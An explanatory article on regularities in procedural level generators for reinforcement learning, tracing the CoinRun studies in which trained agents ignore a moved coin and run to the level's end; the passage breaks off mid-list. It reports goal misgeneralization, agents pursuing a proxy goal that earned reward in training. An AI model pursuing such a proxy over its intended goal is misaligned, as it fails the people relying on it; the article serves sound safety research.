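# Exploitable regularities in procedural level generators for reinforcement learning

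## Level generators and the memorization they were built to prevent

A procedural level generator is a program that builds game levels, mazes or other practice environments from random numbers by fixed rules. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers use generators to give the agent a practically endless stream of new levels, so that it cannot succeed by memorizing a few. But because the generator's rules stay the same, its levels share features that the task does not require, such as an object that always stands in the same corner or a course that always runs in the same direction. Such a feature is called a regularity. An agent can come to rely on a regularity instead of the skill that the designer wanted, and its score may not drop until someone builds a level that breaks the pattern.

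The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was at the right end of every level. Agents learned to run right, and they often ignored the coin once researchers moved it. A similar difficulty arises when developers train language models on problems generated from templates.

### Learning to play a platform game

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple game in which the agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level. A single coin lies at the far right, with moving and stationary obstacles in between, and touching an obstacle kills the character. One attempt at a level is called an episode, and it ends when the character dies, takes the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps.

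At each step the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character and picks an action, such as jumping or moving right. It receives a fixed positive reward for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. During training, Cobbe and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin reached after 500 steps is worth about 61% of its full value at the start of the episode.

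The policy is the part of the agent that turns an image into a probability for each action. In CoinRun it is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to increase the return. Cobbe and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO commonly trains the policy, called the actor, together with a second function, called the critic, which estimates how much return is still to come from the current situation.

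Training alternates between playing and updating. The agent plays for a fixed number of steps in many copies of the game, and the algorithm then computes an advantage for each action, which measures how much better things went than the critic had estimated. In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward at that step, plus the discounted estimate for the next situation, minus the estimate for the current one. If the character clears a saw and the critic's estimate rises, the advantage is positive, and the update makes that jump more likely in similar images. If the character hits the saw, the episode ends with no further reward, so the advantage is negative.

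PPO also limits how far a single batch of experience can move the policy. Let A be the advantage of an action and r the ratio between its probability under the new policy and under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

min( r·A , clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds r inside the stated range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. An action with a positive advantage then earns no further credit once its probability has grown to 1.2 times the old value. Schulman and colleagues tested the effect on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1. With the limit at 0.2 the average score was 0.82, and with no limit at all it was −0.39, worse than random. Implementations usually add an entropy bonus, a term that favours spread-out action probabilities and so keeps the agent exploring.

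The update raises the probability of the actions that came before a reward, given what the image showed at the time. No term in these formulas refers specifically to the coin. If the coin and the end of the level always appear together, a network that responds to the coin takes the same actions, and receives the same updates, as one that responds to the end of the level.

### From seed to level

A computer generates pseudorandom numbers by a deterministic rule that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed yields the same sequence of numbers and therefore exactly the same level. CoinRun's generator first draws a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences how many sections the course has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear. The generator accepts 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion.

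Seeds make it easy to train an agent on one set of levels and test it on others, called unseen levels. The training code that OpenAI published for its later suite of generated games has one option for the number of levels and another for the lowest seed, so a single command can switch from one set of 500 levels to a different 500. The generalization gap is the difference between the agent's score on the training levels and its score on unseen levels. A large gap means that the agent has memorized what to do in particular levels without acquiring a skill that carries over to new ones.

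The split between training and test data is routine in most of machine learning, but reinforcement learning had largely not used it. Researchers trained agents on a fixed set of Atari games and reported scores on the same games. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the post that announced CoinRun, likened this to testing on the training set. Under those conditions, an agent could score well by memorizing. Brute, an algorithm that searches for good sequences of button presses without looking at the screen, at one time beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games.

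### Memorized mazes

That last figure comes from Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), who set out to measure how much agents memorize in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They built a small grid maze in which the agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones, and scaled the rewards so that the most an agent could earn in any maze was 2.1. A seed determined each level, and the training and test levels came from separate pools of seeds. During training, an additional worker process repeatedly copied the latest network and played the test levels with it, without contributing to the learning.

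The agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels, and all of them reached the best possible score on those levels, so their training scores did not show how well they would do on unseen ones. In the simplest mazes, agents with a convolutional network (the usual type for images) averaged −0.1 on unseen levels after training on 10 levels, 1.2 after 100, and 2.0 after 1,000. They reached the maximum of 2.1 only after training on 10,000.

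Zhang and colleagues then made it impossible to learn anything general from the training levels by flipping the sign of each object's reward with probability one half. The seed determined which objects were flipped, so the rewards in a given level never changed. An object's appearance therefore no longer indicated its value, and an agent could do well only by memorizing individual levels. The agents still scored 2.0 out of 2.1 on 1,000 such levels. On 10,000 levels they scored 1.2, which shows that the network's capacity was limited, though the limit was rather high. On ordinary unseen levels they averaged about −0.1.

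The usual remedy for memorization at the time was to add noise to the game. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. With random starts, the agent begins each episode in a different place. Both expose an algorithm like Brute, whose fixed button sequence fails at the first disturbance, but they did little to stop neural-network agents from memorizing. Random starts in training raised test scores slightly, but the agents still fit the flipped rewards almost perfectly. Noise was also a poor test for memorization. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that had memorized their training levels kept high scores on those levels under sticky actions, random starts or both. They recommended separate training and test levels even for games that already contain randomness.

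### Counting levels in CoinRun

To find out how many levels are enough to prevent memorization, Cobbe and colleagues trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and a ninth on an unbounded supply in which practically every episode brought a new level. Each agent trained for 256 million steps. OpenAI puts the average episode at about 100 steps, so each agent played about 2.5 million episodes. An agent with 100 levels would therefore play each one about 25,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels would play each about 160 times. OpenAI's own post gives a higher range, "thousands to millions". The agent with the unbounded supply saw roughly 2 million levels once each.

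Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment with two networks, a small one of three convolutional layers and a deeper one. They averaged each score over 10,000 episodes and did not adjust the agent further at test time. Because the coin is the only source of reward, the score tracks the share of levels in which the agent gets it.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
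|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.7 | 95.87 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| Unbounded | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

Cobbe and colleagues concluded from the small network's results that overfitting (their term for the gap) is substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. With the deeper network, the gap had almost closed by 4,000, so the number of levels an agent needs depends on the network. It also depends on the game. In a plain maze-navigation task where the agent saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it, an agent trained on 16,000 levels scored 99.19 on those and 87.49 on unseen ones, and the gap fell below one point only at 64,000.

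Noise worked better here than in the mazes. On a set of 500 levels, Cobbe and colleagues found that replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones, or raising the entropy bonus, improved scores on unseen levels more than standard techniques such as dropout and data augmentation. The two studies are compatible, because noise in training can push an agent towards a more general skill even though replaying the training levels with noise is a poor way to test for that skill.

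### Sixteen games and a fixed sequence

CoinRun was a single game and might have been unrepresentative, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) built the Procgen Benchmark, a set of sixteen generated games that includes CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels from each game. The agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost all the games, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), reports that agents begin to generalize only with 500 to 1,000 training levels. The benchmark's standard protocol uses the lower end of that range, training agents on 500 levels and testing them on the generator's full output.

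In many of the games, the score on the training levels also rose as the set grew beyond a certain size. In machine learning, a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which what the agent learns on the easy levels of a varied set helps it with the rest. They also warn against treating a small gap between training and test scores as success, since in some games the gap was small only because the agents played badly on both training and unseen levels.

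In another experiment in the same study, Cobbe and colleagues reproduced the older way of training by putting each game's levels in a fixed order, much as Atari games do. Every episode began on the first level, success led to the next, and any failure ended the episode. An agent could in principle continue indefinitely, but it rarely got past the twentieth level in any of the games, even on the easier of the two difficulty settings.

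In most games the training curves looked healthy. The agents became competent at the first several levels, which gave what Cobbe and colleagues call "an illusion of meaningful progress". At test time the researchers changed only the sequence of levels, drawing it at random. Scores collapsed, and the researchers concluded that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general. The scoring exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since an agent that fails on its first unfamiliar level cannot earn anything on later ones. But the outcome fits the maze results, where agents trained on ten levels also played those levels perfectly and failed on others.

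### The limit of unseen levels

Testing an agent on levels from held-out seeds is a good way to detect memorization. The generator makes the training and held-out levels by the same rules, and they differ only in whether the agent has seen them before, so the gap in performance between them is a clean measure of memorization. But the gap can't detect whether the agent relies on regularities that appear in both sets.

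An agent that does well on unseen levels must be using something that stays constant from one level to the next. In the mazes used by Zhang and colleagues, an object is worth the same wherever the generator places it. Convolutional networks benefited from this because they apply the same filters at every position in an image. With 1,000 training levels, they scored 2.0 on unseen mazes, while networks without that property scored 1.6. Relying on this constant was part of playing the mazes as intended. The position of CoinRun's coin is just as constant, but relying on it is not part of the intended task. Testing on held-out seeds cannot distinguish the two cases, because relying on the constant works in every level the generator can produce.

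Cobbe and colleagues write that an agent must learn a policy "robust across all axes of variation" to master a Procgen game. This applies only to the features that vary. CoinRun's generator varies the sections, crates and obstacles but always puts the coin at the far right. The deeper network scored 98.29 on unseen levels after unbounded training, which is strong evidence against memorization. But an agent that heads for the right-hand end would be expected to score as well as one that looks for the coin. Training on more seeds would not distinguish the two, because all 4.3 billion seeds put the coin in the same place.

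## How a generator puts regularities into its levels

A generator builds a level through a series of decisions, such as how many platforms to include, where to place the enemies and which background picture to use. The programmer writes a rule for each decision. Some rules give the same result in every level, like the one that puts CoinRun's coin at the far right. Others draw a random number within limits the programmer chose. A draw may also depend on an earlier draw, which makes two features of the level vary together.

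Someone who only uses a benchmark sees little of how its levels are generated. A Procgen user picks a difficulty setting, usually easy or hard, and seeds, which give no information about what the levels contain. Tan, Wang and Wang (2023) pointed out in *C-Procgen* that some levels in the easy setting are harder than some in the hard one. They rewrote the benchmark's code so that researchers could set more than 200 parameters across the sixteen games, including the size of the visible region, the character's speed and the number of sections in a level. The original developers had written the values or ranges of these parameters into the code. Anyone can read that code, and according to OpenAI the part specific to one game is often under 300 lines.

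### Layout

In games where the character follows a course, the generator lays the course piece by piece. Climber's generator adds platforms one after another and makes each one reachable. Ninja's generator does the same but sometimes adds platforms that lead nowhere useful. In FruitBot, where a robot collects fruit while the screen scrolls, the generator places a series of barriers with gaps of random width. The spacing and the gaps differ from level to level, but the general direction of travel stays the same.

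Leaper is modelled on the arcade game Frogger. The player always crosses a group of road lanes first, then hops from log to log across a river. The generator draws the number of road lanes and the number of water lanes, and Cobbe and colleagues report that the two are positively correlated, so a level with a wide road tends to have a wide river. CoinRun's features are linked in a similar way, because the generator draws a single difficulty value that affects several features of the course. The link in CoinRun was deliberate, and it produced a mixture of easy and hard levels that helped the agent learn.

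Cellular automata generate the layouts of CaveFlyer, in which the player steers a starship through caves, and Jumper, in which a rabbit looks for a carrot. A cellular automaton works on a grid of cells, each of which might be rock or empty. It updates all the cells several times by a fixed rule about their neighbours, for example that a cell becomes rock if most of the cells around it are rock. These updates turn random noise into caverns and walls. Jumper's generator starts the process from a maze-like structure. The caves differ from level to level, but they share a texture because the same local rule produces them all.

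### Kruskal's algorithm

Three of the games, Maze, Heist and Chaser, build their layouts with Kruskal's algorithm, which Joseph Kruskal published in 1956 to find the shortest set of links connecting all the points of a network. The program starts with a grid that has a wall between every two neighbouring cells, and puts each cell in its own group. It then goes through the walls in random order. If the cells on either side of a wall belong to different groups, the program removes the wall and merges the groups. Otherwise, a route already connects the cells, so the wall stays. At the end, all the cells are in one group.

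Every maze made this way is connected and has no loops, so exactly one route joins any two cells. A player who keeps one hand on the wall will therefore eventually pass through every cell, including the one with the goal, without planning a route. In a maze with loops, the same player can circle forever without reaching the goal. The number of walls removed is also the same for every maze of a given size, because each removal reduces the number of groups by one. A grid of 5 by 5 cells always loses 24 of its 40 inner walls, whatever the order.

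The algorithm also favours some mazes over others, even though it picks the walls in random order. *Linking and Cutting Spanning Trees* (2018) illustrates this with the smallest convenient case, four points that can each connect to the other three. In terms of rooms, there are six possible doors, and sixteen different ways to connect all four rooms with three doors. A fair method would produce each with probability 1/16. Now take the layout in which room 1 has a door to each of the others:

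- The first door must be one of room 1's three, out of six: 3/6.
- The second must be one of its remaining two, out of five: 2/5.
- A door between the two rooms just attached would close a loop, so the program would discard it. That leaves three doors to the last room, and one of them is right: 1/3.

The product is 1/15, slightly more than the fair share. In larger mazes the bias produces a recognizable style. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), which generated mazes with several algorithms, describes Kruskal's as biased towards short local connections and dead ends. Randomized depth-first search, which carves a passage until it gets stuck and then backtracks, tends to produce long corridors. Wilson's algorithm, which builds the maze from random walks and erases any loop they make, gives every loop-free maze the same probability, but it never produces a maze with loops.

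The generator for Chaser, a game resembling Pac-Man in which enemies pursue the player, builds a maze with Kruskal's algorithm and then removes walls until no dead ends remain. This introduces loops, and a fleeing player never gets stuck in a dead end.

### Placing goals and obstacles

Cobbe and colleagues write that Procgen's generators usually place objects by drawing uniformly from the valid locations. The goal in CaveFlyer and the exit in Miner, a digging game, have no prescribed place, so the player has to find them on the screen. But CoinRun's coin has a fixed place, and Ninja's only goal, a mushroom, is always at the end of the level. In Climber, the player earns a small reward for each star and a larger one for collecting them all. Stars appear near most platforms with a fixed probability, but the final platform always has one, so the player must go all the way up to complete a level.

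Other rules don't fix the position of any one object but restrict where objects can be relative to each other. Chaser's generator places three large stars, which make the enemies vulnerable for a while, in three different quadrants of the map. A player who has seen a star in the upper left can therefore rule out that quadrant for the other two. If the generator chose each star's quadrant independently and uniformly, the three would land in different quadrants in only 24 of 64 cases, or 37.5%.

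The study that introduced CoinRun also included CoinRun-Platforms, a variant without the fixed coin position. It scatters several coins at random across the platforms of a larger level. Each coin gives a reward of 1, and collecting all of them adds 9 more. The agent has to explore and sometimes retrace its steps, so always moving right would leave coins behind. Even with unlimited levels, training took about 6 billion steps to converge, compared with the 256 million steps that the CoinRun agents received. The larger levels and the need for memory contributed to the longer training, along with the random placement.

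### Keeping levels solvable

A generator that placed everything freely would often produce levels where the goal can't be reached. An agent can't learn how to reach the goal from such levels, and they lower the best average score that any agent could achieve. The designers therefore added constraints. Climber's generator leaves out any enemy that would block the only way up. In Jumper, spikes can't stand next to each other, since a row of them might be impassable, and the generator roughens long vertical walls so that the rabbit has ledges to climb. Heist places keys and coloured locks at random, as long as the player can still reach the gem.

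Each of these constraints is itself a regularity. In Climber, the generator guarantees a way up, so the agent never has to judge whether the next platform is too far away. In Heist, the generator never puts the key to a lock that the player must open behind that lock, so the agent has no reason to consider the possibility.

By default, the generators for CaveFlyer and Jumper remove paths that do not lead to the goal, which is more than solvability requires. Cobbe and colleagues wanted games that need little memory, so that other difficulties would be easier to study, and an agent without memory could keep re-entering the same dead-end cave. With those paths removed, an agent can usually reach the goal by following the passage. The benchmark also has a memory mode, which keeps the side paths and enlarges the world. Cobbe and colleagues write that together such changes make the games "dramatically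 more difficult".

The constraints do not always work. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of levels in every game were solvable, but according to OpenAI's documentation, about 7% of Jumper levels end after a single step because the rabbit starts on top of an obstacle or the carrot. The vast majority of these levels give no reward. In about 0.5% of CaveFlyer levels, the ship starts beside an enemy and dies at once, and a few Miner levels have a diamond or an exit that the player can't reach. OpenAI left the faults in place so that researchers could reproduce published results.

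### Graphics and timing

The generator also determines how the level looks. In every Procgen game it picks backgrounds and sprites, the small pictures that represent characters and objects, from a pool of artwork whose size varies by game. Training levels and unseen levels use the same pool. An agent may therefore recognize an enemy by details of its picture, and a test on new seeds will not show whether it would recognize an enemy drawn differently. OpenAI's code includes options that remove the backgrounds, restrict a game to one theme or replace the artwork with single-colour rectangles.

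The US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark* extends Procgen so that researchers can withhold some player sprites, enemy sprites, backgrounds or platform difficulties during training and introduce them in testing. "OOD" stands for out of distribution, meaning that the test levels follow different rules from the training levels. According to the extension's documentation, the original benchmark draws each of these features independently, so the background does not help predict the enemies. Researchers cannot withhold goal positions.

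Some events in a level also follow a schedule. In BossFight, the player fights a much larger starship and can damage it only once its shields drop after a set delay. The generator varies the boss's health and the order of its attacks. It also varies when enemies appear in StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, and when cars and logs appear in Leaper. All sixteen games are deterministic, so the same actions in a given level always produce the same result. The seed fixes even the seemingly random movements of Chaser's enemies. A game can also show information about time or movement, as the first version of CoinRun did by painting the character's velocity on the screen.

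### Five kinds of regularity

The regularities described so far fall into five kinds, grouped by the property of the level they concern. Each regularity lets an agent learn a habit that earns reward only while the regularity holds.

| Kind | Examples | Habit that would pay off |
|---|---|---|
| Position | CoinRun's coin at the far right, Ninja's mushroom at the end | Heading for the end without looking for the object |
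| Structure | No loops in Kruskal mazes, no side paths in CaveFlyer | Following a wall or a passage without planning |
| Quantity | Three stars in Chaser, a roughly fixed number of diamonds in Miner | Stopping the search after the usual number |
| Appearance | A limited pool of sprites and backgrounds | Recognizing an enemy by incidental details of its picture |
| Timing | A set delay before BossFight's shields drop | Attacking at the usual moment without checking the shields |

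A single rule can produce several kinds of regularity at once. For example, Kruskal's algorithm fixes both the structure of a maze and, for a given size, the number of its openings.

Many regularities are desirable, and a generator without any would leave nothing to learn. Spikes always hurt the agent, for example, and a key always opens a lock of its own colour. The designer wants the agent to rely on these facts in every level, including levels from other generators, but not on the position of the coin in CoinRun. The guarantee that every level can be solved is an intermediate case. It is useful in training, and an agent that always assumes a way forward will do well in the benchmark. But the same assumption would be a handicap where some tasks are impossible and the right response is to give up early.

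### Scores without looking

Some regularities pay off even for an agent that cannot see. Cobbe and colleagues measured this for each Procgen game by training a blind policy, one whose images they had masked out. Its average return, R_min, shows in their words what is "trivially achievable". They paired it with R_max, an approximate upper limit, and converted an agent's average return R into a normalized score:

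R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

In CoinRun a coin is worth 10, so R_max is 10, and the blind policy scored 5. An agent that collects the coin in eight levels out of ten has an average return of 8 and a normalized score of (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. The same return in Maze on the hard setting gives a higher score, (8 − 4)/(10 − 4) or about 0.67, because the blind policy scored only 4 there.

The upper limit on the score was easy to calculate in eleven of the games. For CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, Cobbe and colleagues generated many levels and averaged the highest possible score in each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score of an agent trained for 8 billion steps. The limit is not always attainable. Because of the faulty levels in Jumper, even a perfect player would average roughly 9.3 out of 10, which is a normalized score of about 0.92 on the hard setting.

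| Game | Where the main reward lies | Blind, hard | Maximum, hard | Blind, easy | Maximum, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the far right | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Maze | Cheese in the maze | 4 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Ninja | Mushroom at the end | 2 | 10 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Heist | Gem behind locks | 2 | 10 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Leaper | Finish line beyond the lanes | 1.5 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Jumper | Carrot in an open world | 1 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
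| Climber | Stars, one always on the last platform | 1 | 12.6 | 2 | 12.6 |
| BigFish | Smaller fish | 0 | 40 | 1 | 40 |

CoinRun has the highest blind score relative to the maximum. Procgen's standard agent has no memory and sees one frame at a time. If the blind policy had the same design, its input never changed, so its action probabilities were the same at every step. Such a policy could do little more than run and jump to the right, which was enough to reach the coin in about half of the levels.

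A blind policy can also score well without a fixed goal position. In Maze, it found the cheese in about 40% of hard levels, although Cobbe and colleagues mention no rule that ties the cheese to a particular spot. This is probably because the mazes range in size from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25, and in the smallest ones aimless movement soon reaches the cheese.

A regularity can also be strong when the blind policy scores low. Ninja's mushroom is as predictable as CoinRun's coin, but the blind policy earned only 2 out of 10 on the hard setting, most likely because the narrow ledges make the mushroom hard to reach without seeing. It earned 3.5 on the easy setting, where the mushroom is also at the end. In BigFish the blind policy earned nothing on the hard setting, which shows that the agent needs to see but not which features of the screen a seeing agent would rely on.

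For the same reason, subtracting R_min does not remove the benefit of CoinRun's fixed coin position. A policy that responds to saws and chasms but not to the coin could still collect it in nearly every level and reach a normalized score close to 1. Masking the whole screen hides the obstacles as well as the coin. A more informative test would hide or move only the coin.

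## CoinRun: the coin at the end of every level

Cobbe and colleagues stated the coin's fixed position as one of the rules of the game in the paper that introduced CoinRun. They wanted a game simple enough for existing algorithms to play almost perfectly, and a coin in a predictable place suited that aim. But no one could tell from scores whether an agent was looking for the coin. In 2020 researchers looked inside a trained network and found signs that the agent was looking for it. In 2021 another group found that an agent ran past the coin when they moved it.

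### A detector for coins

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used PPO to train a convolutional network on the original version of CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The trained agent failed roughly one level in 200. The researchers then used interpretability techniques to work out what the parts of the network responded to.

They recorded the output of one layer of the network on a few thousand screens and broke it down into a small number of recurring patterns. For each pattern, they collected the patches of screen that activated it most strongly. One pattern responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, and another to long walls facing left.

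They measured how much each pattern contributed to the critic's estimate. Because the coin is the only reward, that estimate is in effect the probability of finishing the level, discounted for time. Their method, integrated gradients, gradually raises the layer's outputs from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each output changes the estimate along the way. The contributions sum exactly to the difference between the final and starting estimates. Coins usually contributed positively and enemies negatively. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked like a coin.

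Hilton and colleagues pointed out that the contributions are hard to read as evidence that the agent had learned to go for the coin, because coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, and the result would be about the same in every level the generator can build. The pattern that responded to coins also responded to a marker in the corner of the screen that turned white when the character ran right at full speed.

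Editing the network gives firmer evidence than measuring contributions. When Hilton and colleagues removed the network's response to buzzsaws, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and the agent's other abilities stayed intact. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

### Moving the coin

The test with a moved coin came out of AI Safety Camp, a programme for small research teams. The team announced it in June 2021 in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), with an accompanying preprint. The peer-reviewed version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), appeared a year later at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

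The team trained an agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of Procgen's CoinRun, on the hard setting. The network had no memory and saw one frame at a time. The actor and critic shared its convolutional layers and had separate layers on top. In training, the coin lay in its usual place, next to a wall. For the test, the generator placed the coin at a random spot the character could reach. The agent had never seen levels like these and received no further training.

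The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. The intended goal is the one the agent is rewarded for, here collecting the coin. A proxy goal, such as moving right, is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward on the training levels. A level with a moved coin is a distinguishing level, because an agent that pursues the proxy goal there gets less reward than one that pursues the coin.

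Langosco and colleagues distinguished goal misgeneralization, in which the agent missed the coin but reached the end of the level, from capability failure, in which it died or got stuck. They measured capability failure on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on levels with a randomly placed coin, so the two rates do not add up to a total failure rate for either set.

Some coins lie on the route the character takes anyway, so even an agent that ignored coins would sometimes touch one. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often the agent would pick up coins it couldn't see. The agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, even when every coin in its training had been at the end of the level. Seeing a coin therefore seems to have affected its route somewhat, but not enough to make it stop for the coin reliably.

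### The critic and the end wall

In PPO the critic helps train the actor, so the actor's behavior could have come from a critic that had learned to value the wrong thing. Langosco and colleagues checked this with 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The critic's average value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

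They also mapped which pixels the estimate was most sensitive to. The end wall showed up at least as strongly as the coin. They treated these maps cautiously, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise the estimate, and concluded only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin.

The critic's high estimate at the wall could mean that the agent was heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. If the actor were aiming for the place where the critic's estimate was highest, the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it after passing through. Instead the agent kept moving right and went through in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. In one typical episode the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the character stood just to the left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training, and the agent then moved away from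 that spot.

The actor had therefore learned something like "move right", and the critic something like "be at the wall". Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". They attribute the difference to the actor and critic having different inductive biases, meaning tendencies to pick one solution over another when both fit the training data.

The actor and critic can disagree at test time because the critic affects the actor only during training, through the advantage of each action. No training level continued beyond the wall, so training never forced them to agree about what to do there. The critic's estimate was also a good forecast on the training levels, where a long wall on the right meant that the coin was within reach. The estimate is a prediction of reward, and the measurement does not show that it is the critic's goal.

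*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some support to the idea that actors and critics learn different things. It found that when the two have separate networks, they systematically extract different information about the environment, and that the actor benefits from information that holds across levels. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared most of their network, so the finding may apply to it only in part. If the difference is general, correcting the critic might not be enough to correct the actor. Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

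### Repeating the experiment

For their first check, Jbkjr and Langosco took the network that Hilton and colleagues had published and ran it in their modified game. Like the agents they had trained themselves, it ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They trained on almost 100 million levels, tested each agent on 1,000 episodes, and averaged the results over ten training runs. They moved the coin by choosing a horizontal position and dropping it there until it landed on something solid. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agents typically ran past it to the end and scored low. Rewards were nearly identical when the coin was invisible, so the agents apparently collected coins only when they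 happened to run into them.

These results make it unlikely that the failure comes from PPO, the lack of memory or too few training levels. DeepMind's agents behaved almost as if the coin weren't there, while the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues responded to it a little. The studies differ in too many ways to tell what caused this small difference.

In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a baseline agent to compare with their own training method, ACE. They used the same number of training levels and steps as Langosco and colleagues. The agent reached the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins. A script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down reached it in 55.50% of levels.

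With 50,000 levels, a difference of 3.63 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that the agent was looking for the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent did better simply because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. On ordinary levels, that skill makes a much bigger difference. Procgen's blind policy reached the coin in about half of them, and good agents reach it in nearly all. An agent that survives much longer than the script but collects only slightly more coins must be passing many of them. In one level the researchers observed, the agent had reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin behind the agent.

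The 59.13% score is not comparable with the rates that Langosco and colleagues published, because the two teams used different baselines. Armstrong and colleagues say that a member of the earlier team confirmed this and considered their scoring method reasonable. The invisible coin is the better baseline for measuring how seeing the coin affects the agent, because it changes only what the agent can see, while the script also differs from the agent in its ability to survive.

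Later studies have tended to use the experiment as a starting point for other questions. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) used the ordinary and the modified game to study an agent that could ask for help. The agent again jumped over a coin in the middle of the level and headed right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used mazes and measured how well the agents did at both the proxy goal and the intended one, because an agent that had lost its way could also score low on the intended goal.

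### The coin detector reconsidered

Moving the coin raised a question about earlier interpretability work by Hilton and colleagues. They had found a feature that responded to coins and a critic that seemed to assign higher value when a coin was present, yet the same network ignored the coin after it was moved.

Jbkjr and Langosco repeated the earlier analysis on levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer contributed to the critic's estimate. Instead of a single coin pattern, there were now several patterns that included coins, some together with buzzsaws and some with coloured ground, and none responded to coins in all surroundings. Jbkjr and Langosco called the results somewhat inconclusive, because the network was clearly sensitive to the coin in some way. They also tracked the critic's estimate through one whole episode. It may have reacted to the coin, but it reacted far more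 strongly when the character was about to reach the right-hand wall.

Jacob Hilton, the main contributor to the 2020 study, replied under the post. He agreed with its main conclusion and wrote that there was "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level. But he raised several problems with the new analysis:

- CoinRun exists in two versions. His network had learned on the original, which shows the character's velocity in the top left corner of the screen. The modified game came from the Procgen version, which does not. The network was therefore facing more than a moved coin.
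- The new analysis used the levels with moved coins both to choose the patterns and to measure their contributions. The old coin pattern might still have contributed something, but too little for the method to select it.
- If the coin did contribute less, the early layers might have responded to it more weakly, or the later layers might have given the response less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture.
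- The example patches for a pattern are the most extreme cases. Coins can fill nearly all of them even if the pattern gives coins only a small weight.

His point about the two versions weakens the replication that used his network and makes the comparison between the old and new patterns hard to interpret. It does not affect the main experiment, because Langosco and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on Procgen's version, where the velocity marker was missing both times.

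The two sets of results are compatible. A network can contain a part that responds to coins in their usual setting, beside a tall wall at the end of a level, without that part steering the character towards coins anywhere else. The brief jump in the estimate that Hilton and colleagues recorded fits this, since the shape the network mistook for a coin was next to a wall. Their analysis described the network correctly on its training levels, where the coin's contribution could not be separated from the wall's.

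### Why "move right" is easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions that must hold for goal misgeneralization to occur:

1. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to acquire skills that carry over to new ones.
2. There must be a proxy goal that goes together with the intended goal in training and comes apart from it in the new situation.

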